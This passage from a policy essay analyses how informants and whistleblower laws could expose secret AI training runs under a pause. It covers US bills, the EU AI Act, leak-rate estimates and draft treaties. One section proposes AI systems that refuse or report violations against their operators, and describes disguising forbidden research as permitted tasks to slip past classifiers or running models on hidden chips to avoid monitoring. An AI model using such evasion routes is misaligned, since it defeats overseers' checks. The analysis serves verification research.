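Sayidali and colleagues consider this the strongest of the federal proposals, but they want Congress to amend it because they think it doesn't address every pressure that keeps AI insiders quiet. They argue that other federal whistleblower laws already have provisions that would. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the defence bill with nearly the same protections. Sayidali and colleagues say this version adds contractors, though Legal 500 reads the original bill as already covering independent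 contractors. Covering contractors matters a great deal under a pause, since many of the people who build and run data centres don't work for the developer. The Act offers no reward, which Beri and Baker consider an important part of any AI whistleblower office.

The original bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and the bill was still pending in November. A June 2026 House draft, described in Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*, also contained whistleblower protections. Its sponsors later split it into several bills, and none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

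California acted first with SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It protects employees of the largest AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. These employees can report a breach of the act's transparency rules or a catastrophic danger, which Sayidali and colleagues put at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal wording, because an employee who sees a serious but uncertain risk may not be able to show that it meets this threshold. SB 53 may not last in its present form. Saxena reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill now before a House committee, would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. Kasanmascheff describes a revised outline from November that would generally let states enforce rules at least as protective as the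 federal ones.

The EU's AI Act applies the 2019 EU whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act, with full effect from August 2026. The directive covers more people than SB 53, including contractors and suppliers' staff. An employer that dismisses someone after a report has to show that it had another reason. The directive doesn't require member states to pay informants. Its protection also depends on a breach of EU law, and the AI Act doesn't limit how much a company may train. A developer that hid a large training run might still break its duty to notify the European Commission of the most powerful models.

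### A technician and a secret training run

Suppose a technician works for a company that operates a data centre in California. The company's records list one hall as empty, but she notices that 4,000 chips there have been running at full load for weeks. A colleague tells her that an American developer is secretly training its next model on them. The developer bought the chips legally, and no pause agreement is in force.

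| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What it would do for her now | What it would do if a US pause law prohibited the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Probably nothing, because she is not on the developer's safety staff | Probably nothing |
| Other state whistleblower law | In force | Usually nothing, because the run is legal | Protect her from retaliation in most states |
| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | In force | Nothing in California; in the EU, protect her if she reports a breach of the AI Act | The same, unless the EU adopts a pause of its own |
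| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending | If enacted, protect her if the Act covers her and she reasonably believes the run is dangerous | If enacted and it covers her, protect her for reporting the breach |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Passed by the Senate, not the House | If enacted, nothing, because nobody broke export controls | If enacted, nothing, unless the run also broke export controls |

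The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is the only US measure in the table that might help her if the run is legal. She can see how much power the hall uses but not what the model can do, so a court might doubt that she had reasonable grounds to think it dangerous. A safety researcher at the developer would have much better grounds. She also works for the data-centre operator, so the Act would protect her only if it covered contractors, and perhaps their staff.

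A prohibition would make an insider's position much easier. If the law banned clusters of more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would, she could recognise a breach by counting the chips, without understanding the model. Ordinary state law would often protect her for reporting it, even if Congress never passed Grassley's bill.

But making the run illegal wouldn't entitle her to a reward. The chip bill covers breaches of export controls, and the Treasury programme covers money laundering and sanctions. Lawmakers who wanted to reward her would have to write a reward into the pause law. They would also have to add immunity for people such as the colleague who told her, if he had helped set up the run.

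### Why a legal run leaves nothing to share

Rewards set as a percentage of a penalty pay nothing when there is no offence. Raising the share from 10% to 30% therefore gives a technician no added reason to report a legal training run, and conscience is the only motive left to weigh against the risks of reporting.

Export controls show how even a narrow prohibition can change what an insider gains by reporting. Under a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, Kasanmascheff reports, an overseas data centre may need a licence if it starts using restricted chips to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. Suppose two data halls in Malaysia hold identical chips and run identical training jobs, one for a Chinese company and one for an American developer. If the operator has no licence, the first job may be illegal, and a technician who reported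 it could earn a share of the fine if the chip bill became law. Reporting the second job would earn her nothing because that job would be legal, although the model might be just as dangerous.

A fixed reward from public funds would avoid the need for a fine, but the authority would still have to decide which information about lawful conduct was valuable, and it might end up paying for companies' ordinary trade secrets. A law that required developers to declare large training runs, without limiting them, would be a smaller step than a pause. Concealing a run would then be an offence, so a technician could report a record that falsely showed a data hall as empty, and the authority could fine the developer.

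Securities law might already do something similar for a company that sells shares. Suppose the developer's prospectus says that it has delayed training, as Anthropic's reportedly did, while the run is under way in the supposedly empty hall. The false statement to investors might be illegal even though the training is not. Legal 500 notes that the SEC has settled charges against two investment advisers over false claims about their use of AI. If the SEC fined the developer heavily enough, the technician could qualify for an award under the SEC's existing programme. She would first have to show that the statement was false and that it mattered to investors. If the developer had told investors nothing about its training plans, she could not use this route.

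## Whether exposure would come soon enough to deter

An insider's report can deter a secret training run only if it is likely to arrive while the verifier can still stop the run. Late exposure is a stronger deterrent to cartels, because prosecutors can still fine the members of a cartel they expose ten years late, whereas a developer that has finished a forbidden model may already have what it wanted.

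### How likely exposure has to be

Let G be what a party gains if nobody stops its secret project in time, F the penalty if somebody does, and P the chance of timely exposure. On average, cheating is worth

(1 − P) × G − P × F

It therefore stops paying when

P > G / (G + F)

If a developer expects a secret run to bring it a lead worth $100 billion, a $10 billion penalty deters cheating only if the chance of timely exposure is above 91%. With a $1.5 billion penalty, the chance has to be above 98.5%. These thresholds fall if the run might fail on its own, but not by much. If the run has only an even chance of producing the lead, the expected gain is $50 billion, and the $10 billion penalty still deters only if the chance of timely exposure is above 83%.

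The smaller penalty is about the most that the EU's AI Act would allow for a very large developer. *Article 101* lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in sales would therefore risk at most $1.5 billion, and only one with more than $330 billion in sales could face a $10 billion fine. A start-up with no sales would risk at most €15 million, so deterring it from pursuing the same $100 billion prize would require a chance of exposure above 99.9%. A pause law that copied this ceiling would set its penalties far too low.

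The condition includes the penalty only when exposure comes in time, because a party that wins may never pay. A developer with a lasting lead could pay the fine out of its winnings, or its government might consider it too valuable to punish. If the authority were certain to collect the fine afterwards, the threshold would fall to 1 − F/G, which is 90% instead of 91% for a $10 billion fine and zero instead of 50% for a $100 billion fine. Late punishment therefore makes a large difference only when the fine is close to the size of the prize, and a winner would fight hardest to avoid a fine that large.

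Some penalties don't require the authority to collect money from a developer whose violation has succeeded. A forced stop denies the developer the model, provided it comes before the developer finishes the model and copies it elsewhere. Inspectors can also seize chips on the day they enter the building. At about $25,000 each, 100,000 H100s are worth $2.5 billion, more than the EU's maximum fine for the company with $50 billion in sales. If the developer rents the chips, the cloud host bears the loss, so it has a reason to ask what they are for.

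Prison works differently because the people imprisoned receive only a small part of G. A manager might expect $10 million in bonuses and shares if the run succeeds, but be willing to give up $40 million to stay out of prison. She should refuse to take part if she thinks the chance of exposure is above 20%. A court could also imprison her after the run had succeeded, unless the project had put the company beyond the courts' reach. A founder with a stake of several billion dollars would be much harder to deter.

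Scher expects that criminalising frontier AI research would cut total effort on it to about 1–10% of its previous level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. Even if he is right, the people who carried on would presumably include those with the most to gain.

### How often secrets leak

Let N be the number of insiders, r the chance that any one of them exposes the project in a given year, and t the project's length in years. If insiders act independently and at a steady rate, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is

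1 − exp(−N × r × t)

The expected number of reports during the project is N × r × t. A 91% chance of exposure requires this number to be about 2.4.

The best-known estimate of the leak rate r comes from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), which tested whether large conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, could stay secret. Grimes took three real secrets that had come out, assumed that each had at least an even chance of being exposed by the time it was, and calculated the lowest leak rate consistent with that assumption.

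| Secret | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 |
| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

Grimes used the PRISM rate of about 0.000004, which is the most favourable to conspirators. At that rate, a six-month project with 2,000 insiders has a 0.4% chance of exposure. At a rate a hundred times higher, 0.0004, the chance is 33% with 2,000 insiders but 1% with 50. The higher rate is only an illustration and exceeds Grimes's highest estimate, which would give 22% for 2,000 insiders.

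His formula also differs slightly from the one above. It puts the expected number of leaks in a year at 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ, which can't exceed one however many people know. At the higher rate, this gives 24% instead of 33% for 2,000 insiders. The cap results from counting by the year. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, reused the PRISM rate but counted by the week, which brings the answer back to 33%.

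The 2016 paper contained a mistake, but it doesn't affect the PRISM rate or the results for a constant number of conspirators. In Grimes's equations for conspiracies whose members die or leave, the chance that a secret had already come out could fall over time. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the equations five weeks after the paper appeared.

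Another commenter on nmrqip's thread objected to the rate itself, arguing that nobody could derive a general rate from three cases when one result was over 50 times the other two. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest.

*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen 2022) identifies two further problems with Grimes's estimate. Grimes sampled only secrets that came out, and nobody can count those that didn't. If only one in five programmes like PRISM leaks within six years, the true rate is about a third of his figure. But he also counted everyone at the NSA, when far fewer people could have known about PRISM. If 300 of the 30,000 knew enough to expose it, his method gives 0.0004, the same as the higher rate above. The true rate could therefore be well above or well below his estimate.

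Hagen argues that leaks and confessions often fail to convince anyone, whereas Grimes assumes that any leak exposes the secret. A verifier needs a report it can check, and such reports are presumably rarer than leaks in general. A large workforce doesn't guarantee exposure either, since the Soviet Union hid its heavily staffed bioweapons programme for years.

The formula is perhaps more useful for calculating how willing insiders would have to be to report a violation. The last column of this table gives the rate needed for a 91% chance of exposure within six months, which would make a $10 billion penalty enough to deter a violation with a $100 billion prize.

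| Insiders | Chance of exposure at r = 0.000004 | Chance of exposure at r = 0.0004 | Share of insiders who would have to report each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.4% | 33% | about 1 in 420 |
| 500 | 0.1% | 10% | about 1 in 100 |
| 50 | 0.01% | 1% | about 1 in 10 |

A rate of one insider in 420 is six times the illustrative rate and about 600 times the PRISM rate. One in ten would be extraordinary in a team that the violator had chosen for its loyalty. Raising the fine is no substitute for a higher chance of exposure, because the fine would have to exceed about $200 billion at a 33% chance and be nearly $10 trillion at 1%.

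### What changes the number of insiders and their willingness to report

N counts only the people who know enough to recognise a violation. If 2,000 people work on a secret project but only 200 know that it is forbidden, the chance of exposure within six months at the higher rate falls from 33% to 4%. The core of a project can be small. Baker and colleagues counted 85 "core contributors" to GPT-4, 222 to Llama 3 and 712 to Gemini, out of the longer lists of names the developers published. At the higher rate, a secret known to only 85 people has a 1.7% chance of coming out in six months, and one known to 712 has a 13% chance. Baker and colleagues also warn that a violator might use only a small, vetted group kept under surveillance.

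Recruiting makes such secrecy harder to keep. If a project approaches 200 researchers to hire 50, the 150 who decline know that somebody is hiring for an unusual project. The field has perhaps tens of thousands of researchers, so word could spread. Scher also suggests sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruiters for a secret project. A researcher who receives a genuine offer would then wonder whether it came from the police, and might report it to be safe.

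Loyalty and money both affect r. Stock grants could be especially effective at keeping staff quiet, because exposing the project would destroy the value of their shares. In the earlier example of an engineer who would lose $5 million by reporting, another $10 million in shares would raise the sanction needed to make reporting worthwhile from about $83 million to $250 million. The violator can't easily do the same for an electrician or a supplier's clerk, since each extra grant would need an explanation. Informant rewards would raise r, though nobody knows whether they would raise it sixfold.

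A verifier can seek out insiders rather than wait for them to come forward. Baker and colleagues propose regular in-person meetings between employees and the verifier, which would make it harder for an employer to suppress reports. If everyone attends, a meeting also doesn't single out the person who talks. Someone might also reveal a violation by accident in an interview, for example because two people's accounts don't match. Lie detectors would help little at present. Scher notes that US intelligence agencies require polygraph tests but that scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening.

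AI is reducing the number of people a project needs. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a review of Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (Diario Popular, *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, 2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. It also found that staff used the models mainly as assistants, and concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the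 evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

Automation can lower both the number of insiders, N, and the time, t. With 2,000 insiders and six months, the chance of exposure at the higher rate is 33%. Halving the team cuts it to 18%, and halving the time as well cuts it to 10%. The effect on t may be weaker than METR's figure suggests, because the chips still determine how long a training run of a given size takes.

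Scher expects a sharper change once AI systems can do the research themselves. A secret project would then need only computing power, rather than both computing power and experts. A violator can copy an AI system at will, and AI systems are considerably harder to find than human researchers. The remaining insiders would be mostly leaders and data-centre staff.

Small-scale research might not need even those people. Scher cites a study on Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 in which about half of the algorithmic innovations took less than roughly 10²¹ operations each. Eight H100s could do that many within three days, even at half their rated speed. Five people working with a few such chips for five years would have only about a 1% chance of exposure at the higher rate. They would still need a large cluster to find out which of their ideas worked at scale. Scher proposes that inspectors review training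 on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods, which could catch the group if it tried its methods there, but not if it had a large hidden cluster of its own.

### AI systems as informants

If AI systems replace human researchers, they might also replace some of the informants. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest designing AI systems to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for the systems of the time, given substantial effort and a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for future systems, much like aligning AI with human intentions. In a footnote, Baker and colleagues go further and suggest that a rule could require developers to train all automated AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them.

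A model only has to recognise a violation to refuse to work on it, and the violator then loses its labour. Reporting is harder because the model also needs a way to reach the verifier, which a project can block by keeping its computers off the internet.

The main objection to both ideas is that the violator controls the model and can leave the behaviour out or remove it by further training. Baker and colleagues reply that the people who do this become potential informants. If the work takes five engineers, though, they add little to the chance of exposure. At the higher rate, they would have a 0.1% chance of exposing the project in six months. They would still make unusually good witnesses, because they would know what the safeguard was for.

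A violator could also hide the purpose of the work by dividing it into tasks that look like ordinary programming. Scher describes a similar weakness in classifiers, the automated filters that check what people ask AI models to do. Users or the models themselves might disguise forbidden research as a permitted task.

False alarms could be a problem too. If one training job in 10,000 breaks the agreement and models wrongly report 1% of the lawful ones, the verifier receives about 100 false reports for every true one and would soon start ignoring reports. Training AI systems to act against their operators is also awkward when a pause may exist partly because governments fear losing control of such systems. A safer design would let the model alert only a fixed channel at the verifier and leave people to decide what to do, though companies would object that their secrets could leak through that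 channel.

Monitoring the use of AI models may be more practical than relying on their judgement. Many AI companies already run classifiers to detect prohibited uses. Scher thinks that adding AI research to those uses would be fairly easy, but that proving to inspectors that the monitoring covered everything would be hard. He also expects fewer legal and ethical objections to intensive monitoring of AI systems than of people. Such monitoring could catch a project that relied on another company's models, but a leading developer could run its own model on hidden chips, since running a model takes relatively few of them.

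### From suspicion to a stopped run

The detection lag has five stages, and the verifier controls only the last two. The table gives hypothetical times for a six-month run.

| Stage | What has to happen | Possible cause of delay | Time in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | An insider realises that the run is forbidden | Compartments, or a lawful project as cover | 6 weeks |
| Deciding | The insider weighs whether to report | Fear, loyalty or money | Already part of r |
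| Reporting | Usable information reaches the verifier | Internal procedures, or finding a lawyer | 1 week |
| Checking | The verifier confirms the report | Vague tips, or a backlog | 4 weeks |
| Acting | An authority stops the run | Court orders and appeals | 2 weeks |

The fixed delays take up 13 of the 26 weeks. Only an insider who decides to report during the other 13 can stop the run, so t in the formula is a quarter of a year instead of half. With 2,000 insiders and the higher rate, the chance of timely exposure falls from 33% to 18%.

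Insiders in real cases often take longer to decide whether to report than a six-month run would allow. Beri and Baker's findings imply that at least two-thirds of the whistleblowers they studied first reported within a year. If the share was exactly two-thirds, and those who had not yet reported came forward at a constant rate, about 42% reported within six months.

Securities and cartel enforcement is slower than a pause would require. The vitamin cartel investigation had lasted more than two years when a member confessed. The original deadlines in the Senate's chip-smuggling bill add up to 240 days, longer than a six-month training run. A pause agreement could set shorter deadlines, as some draft treaties do.

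However, the verifier can stop a run before it has proved a case, as long as it has enough evidence to enter a building and look. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand short-notice inspections of any facility in any member state, which cannot refuse, though Scher notes that no member has yet demanded one. A pause law could likewise allow an inspection and a temporary halt on modest evidence, and require much stronger evidence for a fine or a prison sentence.

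Mistaken halts would be cheap by comparison. If an hour on one chip costs $2, stopping 4,000 chips for a week would cost a law-abiding company about $1.3 million, which the verifier could repay. If such a rule cut the time for checking and acting from six weeks to one, the chance of timely exposure in the example would rise from 18% to 24%.

Making the preparations illegal would help more. Suppose the violator spends a year acquiring chips and fitting out the hall before the six-month run, with the same 2,000 people involved throughout. If the law forbids only the run, insiders have nothing to report during that year. If it also bans large clusters outside monitored sites, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does, an insider can report the chips as soon as they arrive. Subtracting 13 weeks for the fixed delays leaves t at 1.25 years, and the chance of timely exposure at the higher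 rate is 63%. That is still short of 91%, but the penalty needed to deter a violator seeking a $100 billion prize falls from about $450 billion to about $58 billion.

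## Citizen reporting in disarmament plans and draft AI treaties

The rewards, penalties and deadlines described so far depend on an authority that wants to catch the violator. When a government breaks a treaty, its own regulators and courts may not want to, and an official who reveals the violation may be committing a crime. Citizen reporting is an old arms-control answer to this problem. A treaty would ask people to report their own government's violations to an international body and require the government to let them.

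### Duty, protection and payment

Such a treaty can impose a legal duty to report, so that an engineer who keeps quiet about a hidden weapons plant breaks the law. It can protect people who report from dismissal, prosecution or worse, and it can pay them. These measures can be used separately or together.

In *World Peace Through World Law* (1958), the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed complete disarmament under a much stronger United Nations. Their plan would have required anyone who knew of a violation to report it to a UN inspection service. The General Assembly would have written rules for rewarding informants and for granting asylum to them and their families.

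In the same year, Seymour Melman of Columbia University edited *Inspection for Disarmament*, a study that discussed "inspection by the people" as a supplement to professional inspectors. In polls in several non-communist countries, many people said they would report secret weapons work in their own countries. But they risked nothing by saying so, and nobody could run the same poll in the Soviet Union, where Western governments most needed to know whether citizens would report violations.

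In a 1961 essay on non-physical inspection, Lewis Bohn suggested questioning officials who would know if their state had hidden a bomb, using a lie detector if necessary. His method doesn't need willing informants, but it does need a reliable test, which polygraphs have not been shown to provide. Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, included citizen reporting in a short story published that year, *The Voice of the Dolphins*.

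In the 1990s Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the wartime atomic bomb project, revived the idea of citizen reporting for a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons and called it societal verification. He wanted the treaty to require each member state to pass a law giving its citizens the right and the duty to report violations to an international authority. He relied mainly on civic duty to motivate reporting.

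A duty to report probably adds little fear of punishment. Suppose the law imposed a $100,000 fine on anyone who knew of a secret AI training run and kept quiet, and the run had a 20% chance of being discovered. The expected fine would be $20,000, which is small compared with the $5 million that the engineer in the earlier example would lose by reporting. The duty might help her more by making her report lawful. If her own country's statute required her to tell the verifier, prosecutors and colleagues would find it harder to call her a traitor.

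But a duty to report can also discourage people from reporting late. An engineer who hesitates for a month has already broken the law, so her report would be evidence against her. A treaty that made reporting compulsory would therefore need leniency for people who reported late.

The obvious Cold War objection was that the duty to report would bind the two sides unequally. An American who found a secret plant could also go to a newspaper or a member of Congress, while a Soviet engineer had no such outlet and much more to fear. A government could also abuse the duty by prosecuting critics for failing to inform on one another. Scher thinks whistleblower channels carry little risk of such abuse compared with other ways of checking on AI research, but he is discussing voluntary reporting.

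### What AI proposals have kept

Recent proposals for AI treaties all protect informants, but they differ on payment, and most no longer include a duty to report. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest five incentives: protection written for the AI and technology sectors, money for verified information, secure anonymous channels, legal support with job protection, and cooperation between countries to protect informants who cross borders. They would accept reports from local residents as well as employees and contractors. The table compares their proposal with the others and with Clark and Sohn's.

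| Proposal | Duty to report | Protection | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Sohn | Yes, for anyone who knows of a violation | Asylum, including for the family | Yes, under rules set by the UN General Assembly |
| Scher and colleagues | No | Ban on retaliation, protected identity, asylum including for the family | No |
| Wasil and colleagues | No | Anonymous channels, legal support, job protection, cooperation across borders | Yes, for verified information |
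| Baker and colleagues | No, but relevant staff would have to attend meetings with the verifier | Anonymity, possibly asylum | Possibly, for confirmed claims |
| Scher | No, but leaders would urge people to report | Anonymous channels, possibly asylum for the family | Yes, on the SEC's model |

Scher comes closest to reviving the duty. He suggests that world leaders publicly declare secret AI development a serious offence, even when a superior has ordered it, and encourage people at every level to report it. His precedent is a 1973 directive in which James Schlesinger, then director of the CIA, ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Such a declaration is easy to make and visible to rivals, but a government that was already cheating could make it too.

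Scher also considers periodic signed statements, in which five or more employees from different divisions declare that their organisation is doing no forbidden research. US law requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify company accounts every quarter, with criminal penalties for false statements. Scher thinks the scheme would be cheap but would not work against a highly competent violator, presumably because the violator could choose signatories who were loyal or did not know about the research.

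The scheme would be stronger if the verifier drew the names at random. Suppose 10 people in a division of 100 know about a secret project. A random draw of five would include at least one of them about 42% of the time, and four quarterly draws would do so about 88% of the time. Anyone drawn who knew about the project would have to lie in writing, refuse to sign, or report it. This would work only for divisions the verifier knew about.

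### The whistleblower clause in the MIRI draft

Article X of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most developed attempt to write citizen reporting into an AI agreement. It covers anyone who in good faith gives credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation, including employees, contractors, suppliers and public officials. It also protects their family members and close associates. For example, it would cover an electrician who wired a hidden warehouse or an official in a defence ministry that ran a secret project.

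Governments that signed the treaty would have to prevent retaliation, including dismissal, blacklisting, imprisonment and violence. Any non-disclosure agreement that blocked a report would be void. Punishing an informant, or revealing an informant's identity without authority, would itself violate the treaty. These protections address a gap that Scher and colleagues see in nuclear arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can receive information about secret nuclear work, but neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the agency's inspection rules protect informants from retaliation by their own government.

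The clause is less clear about informants who took part in the violation. It forbids retaliatory criminal action against informants, but a government could prosecute a researcher for training the forbidden model and claim to be punishing only the training. A provision granting immunity to participants who come forward would make their protection clear.

The draft also has conflicting rules that could deter the most valuable informants. The treaty's technical body accepts informants' reports and must keep their identities secret except when disclosure is strictly necessary. But under the same article, it must give the United States and China everything it receives and "does not filter or withhold information" from them. An engineer who reported a secret Chinese project to this body would be sending her evidence to the Chinese government's own verification staff. Even without her name, a description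 of the project might identify her if only a few people knew the details.

She could avoid this by reporting directly to another government, since the clause also covers reports to any member state. But her own government would find it easier to present such a report as espionage. A better rule might delay sharing a report with the accused state until inspectors had reached the site, although governments might then object to secret accusations.

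A separate article of the draft proposes interviews with researchers, which raise a similar difficulty. The United States and China would conduct the interviews, but the researcher's home state could oversee them to prevent misconduct. A researcher could hardly reveal a state project in front of an official from that state.

### Asylum without a reward

Member states would have to offer informants and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, as well as travel documents and safe transit. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution, but Scher and colleagues think it may need an amendment or a supplementary agreement to make clear that people who report AI violations can qualify. Otherwise, an asylum court might decide that an engineer who had broken her country's secrecy law faced ordinary prosecution rather than persecution.

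Scher and colleagues cite two American precedents. The CIA Act of 1949 allowed the United States to admit up to a hundred defectors and close family members a year if officials judged that admitting them served national security or intelligence. The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992 offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other advanced fields.

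These numbers would be ample for informants. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, so 750 visas would cover 15% of them, and a verifier might need only one or two good reports a year. But both laws let the United States choose people it wanted, while the treaty would make asylum an obligation for both sides. An American engineer who reported a secret Pentagon project could claim protection in China, and the US Senate seems unlikely to approve that easily.

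The draft includes no payments to informants. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that payment would strengthen the incentive to report, but worry that people would see it as "paying citizens to defect on their own countries". Their commentary on interviews, however, suggests that states could offer whistleblowers financial incentives as well as asylum. They also cite the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work, as a model for paying AI researchers who might lose their jobs under a halt.

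A resettlement payment might be easier to defend than a bounty. If the country that took in the engineer paid her $150,000 a year for 20 years, she would receive $3 million, ignoring interest, and her expected loss would fall from $5 million to $2 million. She would then need much less conviction to report. Like a fixed reward, the payment would not require a fine, but it would have to depend on a confirmed report, or people could invent violations to emigrate.

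### From a report to an inspection

An informant's report is useful only if someone acts on it. Under the draft, a government that suspects a violation can ask the accused state for an explanation or ask the treaty's Executive Council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The table shows the deadlines if it does both.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The accused state acknowledges the concern | 36 hours after notification |
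| The accused state explains itself | 5 days after notification |
| The Executive Council decides whether to inspect | None in the articles on inspections and disputes |
| The accused state admits inspectors | 24 hours after the Council's decision |

If the Council decided immediately, inspectors could enter the site about six days after the first complaint. That is close to the one-week limit on checking and acting in the earlier example, which raised the chance of timely exposure of a six-month run with 2,000 insiders from 18% to 24%. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to 10 days for the explanation alone. Scher and colleagues cut this to five days because AI moves quickly, and say that even five may be too long.

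Asking for an explanation also warns the violator. A state asked on Monday about a particular warehouse would have until Saturday to answer, and could move the chips in the meantime. A government with a good informant would do better to go straight to the Council. Once the Council called an inspection, officials from another member state could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The violator could still erase the model within minutes, but it would struggle to remove several thousand chips. The chips would be enough to prove a violation, since the draft forbids more than 16 H100s or their equivalent outside monitored sites.

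The weakest point is that the Council must approve inspections by consensus. Its initial members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues model their procedure, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it. A state that vetoed an inspection under the AI draft would look guilty, but the informant would have taken the risk and no inspection would follow.

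The draft also limits inspections to 20 a year in any one country, unless the Council agrees to change the number. The limit protects states from harassment, but a violator could exploit it by having agents submit plausible tips about lawful data centres until inspectors had used up their visits. The verifier would therefore need to check tips against other evidence, such as electricity use or chip sales, before inspecting.

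If diplomacy and sanctions failed, the draft would allow member states to take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues present these as a last resort. Still, an engineer deciding whether to report a violation might worry that her report could lead to an attack on the building where her colleagues work, rather than an inspection. A treaty could reassure her by promising that an informant's report alone would never justify force.

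### Meeting the verifier in person

The draft says little about how an informant under surveillance would get a message out. In an appendix to their paper on verification, Baker and colleagues point out that standard tools for secure communication, including the anonymity network Tor, do not protect someone whose screen is on camera or whose computer the employer has compromised. They propose holding the regular meetings mentioned earlier in a building near the employer's offices that the verifier controls.

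Suppose a state has agreed to let the verifier meet the staff of a large AI developer. The channel would work as follows:

1. The developer and the verifier agree which employees are relevant, and the verifier checks that the list is genuine. It can compare names with published research and social media, test whether people know what their jobs require, and ask whether the headcount is normal for such a project.
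2. The developer sends these employees to the building at regular intervals, whether or not they have anything to report.
3. Every visit lasts the same time. An employee who reports a secret training run leaves after as many minutes as one who has nothing to say.
4. The employee checks the developer's declarations about her own work. The developer loads them onto a computer, and a representative of each side supervises without being able to see the screen. If the declaration says that her project used 500 chips and she knows it used 3,000, she has found a violation without needing to know what the others were for.
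5. The verifier copies a short digital fingerprint of the declarations from the computer. This lets it confirm that the developer has told the employees the same story that it has told inspectors, without seeing the contents.
6. If the employee reports something, she may describe the suspected violation in general terms and say where to look. She may not hand over the developer's models, data or code.

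The limits on disclosure are meant to make the channel acceptable to the inspected state, which would otherwise suspect the verifier of stealing secrets. The two sides would also agree in advance on what the verifier may ask. Employees could then tell their employer if an interviewer pressed them for trade secrets, so the interviews would offer some check on both sides. Baker and colleagues also suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries as interviewers, which might make the interviews easier to trust.

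The number of interviewers needed depends on how many employees attend. With 200 relevant employees and 20-minute visits, one interviewer would need about eight working days to see them all. Baker and colleagues note that the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each employ around 100,000 people. Seeing everyone at a company that size every month would take more than 200 full-time interviewers, so the verifier would have to choose whom to see and could miss the one technician who had noticed something suspicious.

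Regular visits can also lengthen the detection lag. In the earlier example, a usable report took one week to reach the verifier. If insiders could report only at monthly meetings, they would wait about two weeks on average, and the chance of timely exposure would fall from 18% to 17%. With quarterly meetings, the wait would be about six and a half weeks and the chance would fall to 11%. These figures assume that the meetings don't make people more willing to talk, though that is the main reason for holding them. A verifier should still keep a second channel open for urgent reports.

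Equal visits conceal who spoke, but the verifier's next step can reveal it. If only four people knew about an unlisted hall and inspectors went straight there the following week, the employer would have four suspects. Delaying the inspection would better protect the informant but give the violator more time. Routine inspections of randomly chosen sites would help, because a visit would not imply that somebody had talked. The MIRI draft allows challenge inspections only on credible information, so each one would suggest an informant or an intelligence source.

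The channel also reaches only the people the state lists. A government could leave the 50 people on a secret project off the list, or send impostors in their place. Baker and colleagues reply that the people who attend could report the deception. That would work if a listed researcher noticed that half her old team had disappeared to a military base, but less well if the project had recruited people nobody on the list knew. For insiders the state isn't watching closely, Baker and colleagues think ordinary anonymous tools might be enough.

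Besides asylum and rewards for confirmed claims, they suggest strengthening the channel with training and changes in hiring and workplace culture. They say the channel could still fail if a violator divided the work so well, and chose such loyal people, that every accomplice lied. The meetings mean more people have to lie to the verifier in person, and how much that helps depends on how many know the truth.

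### How ready the method is

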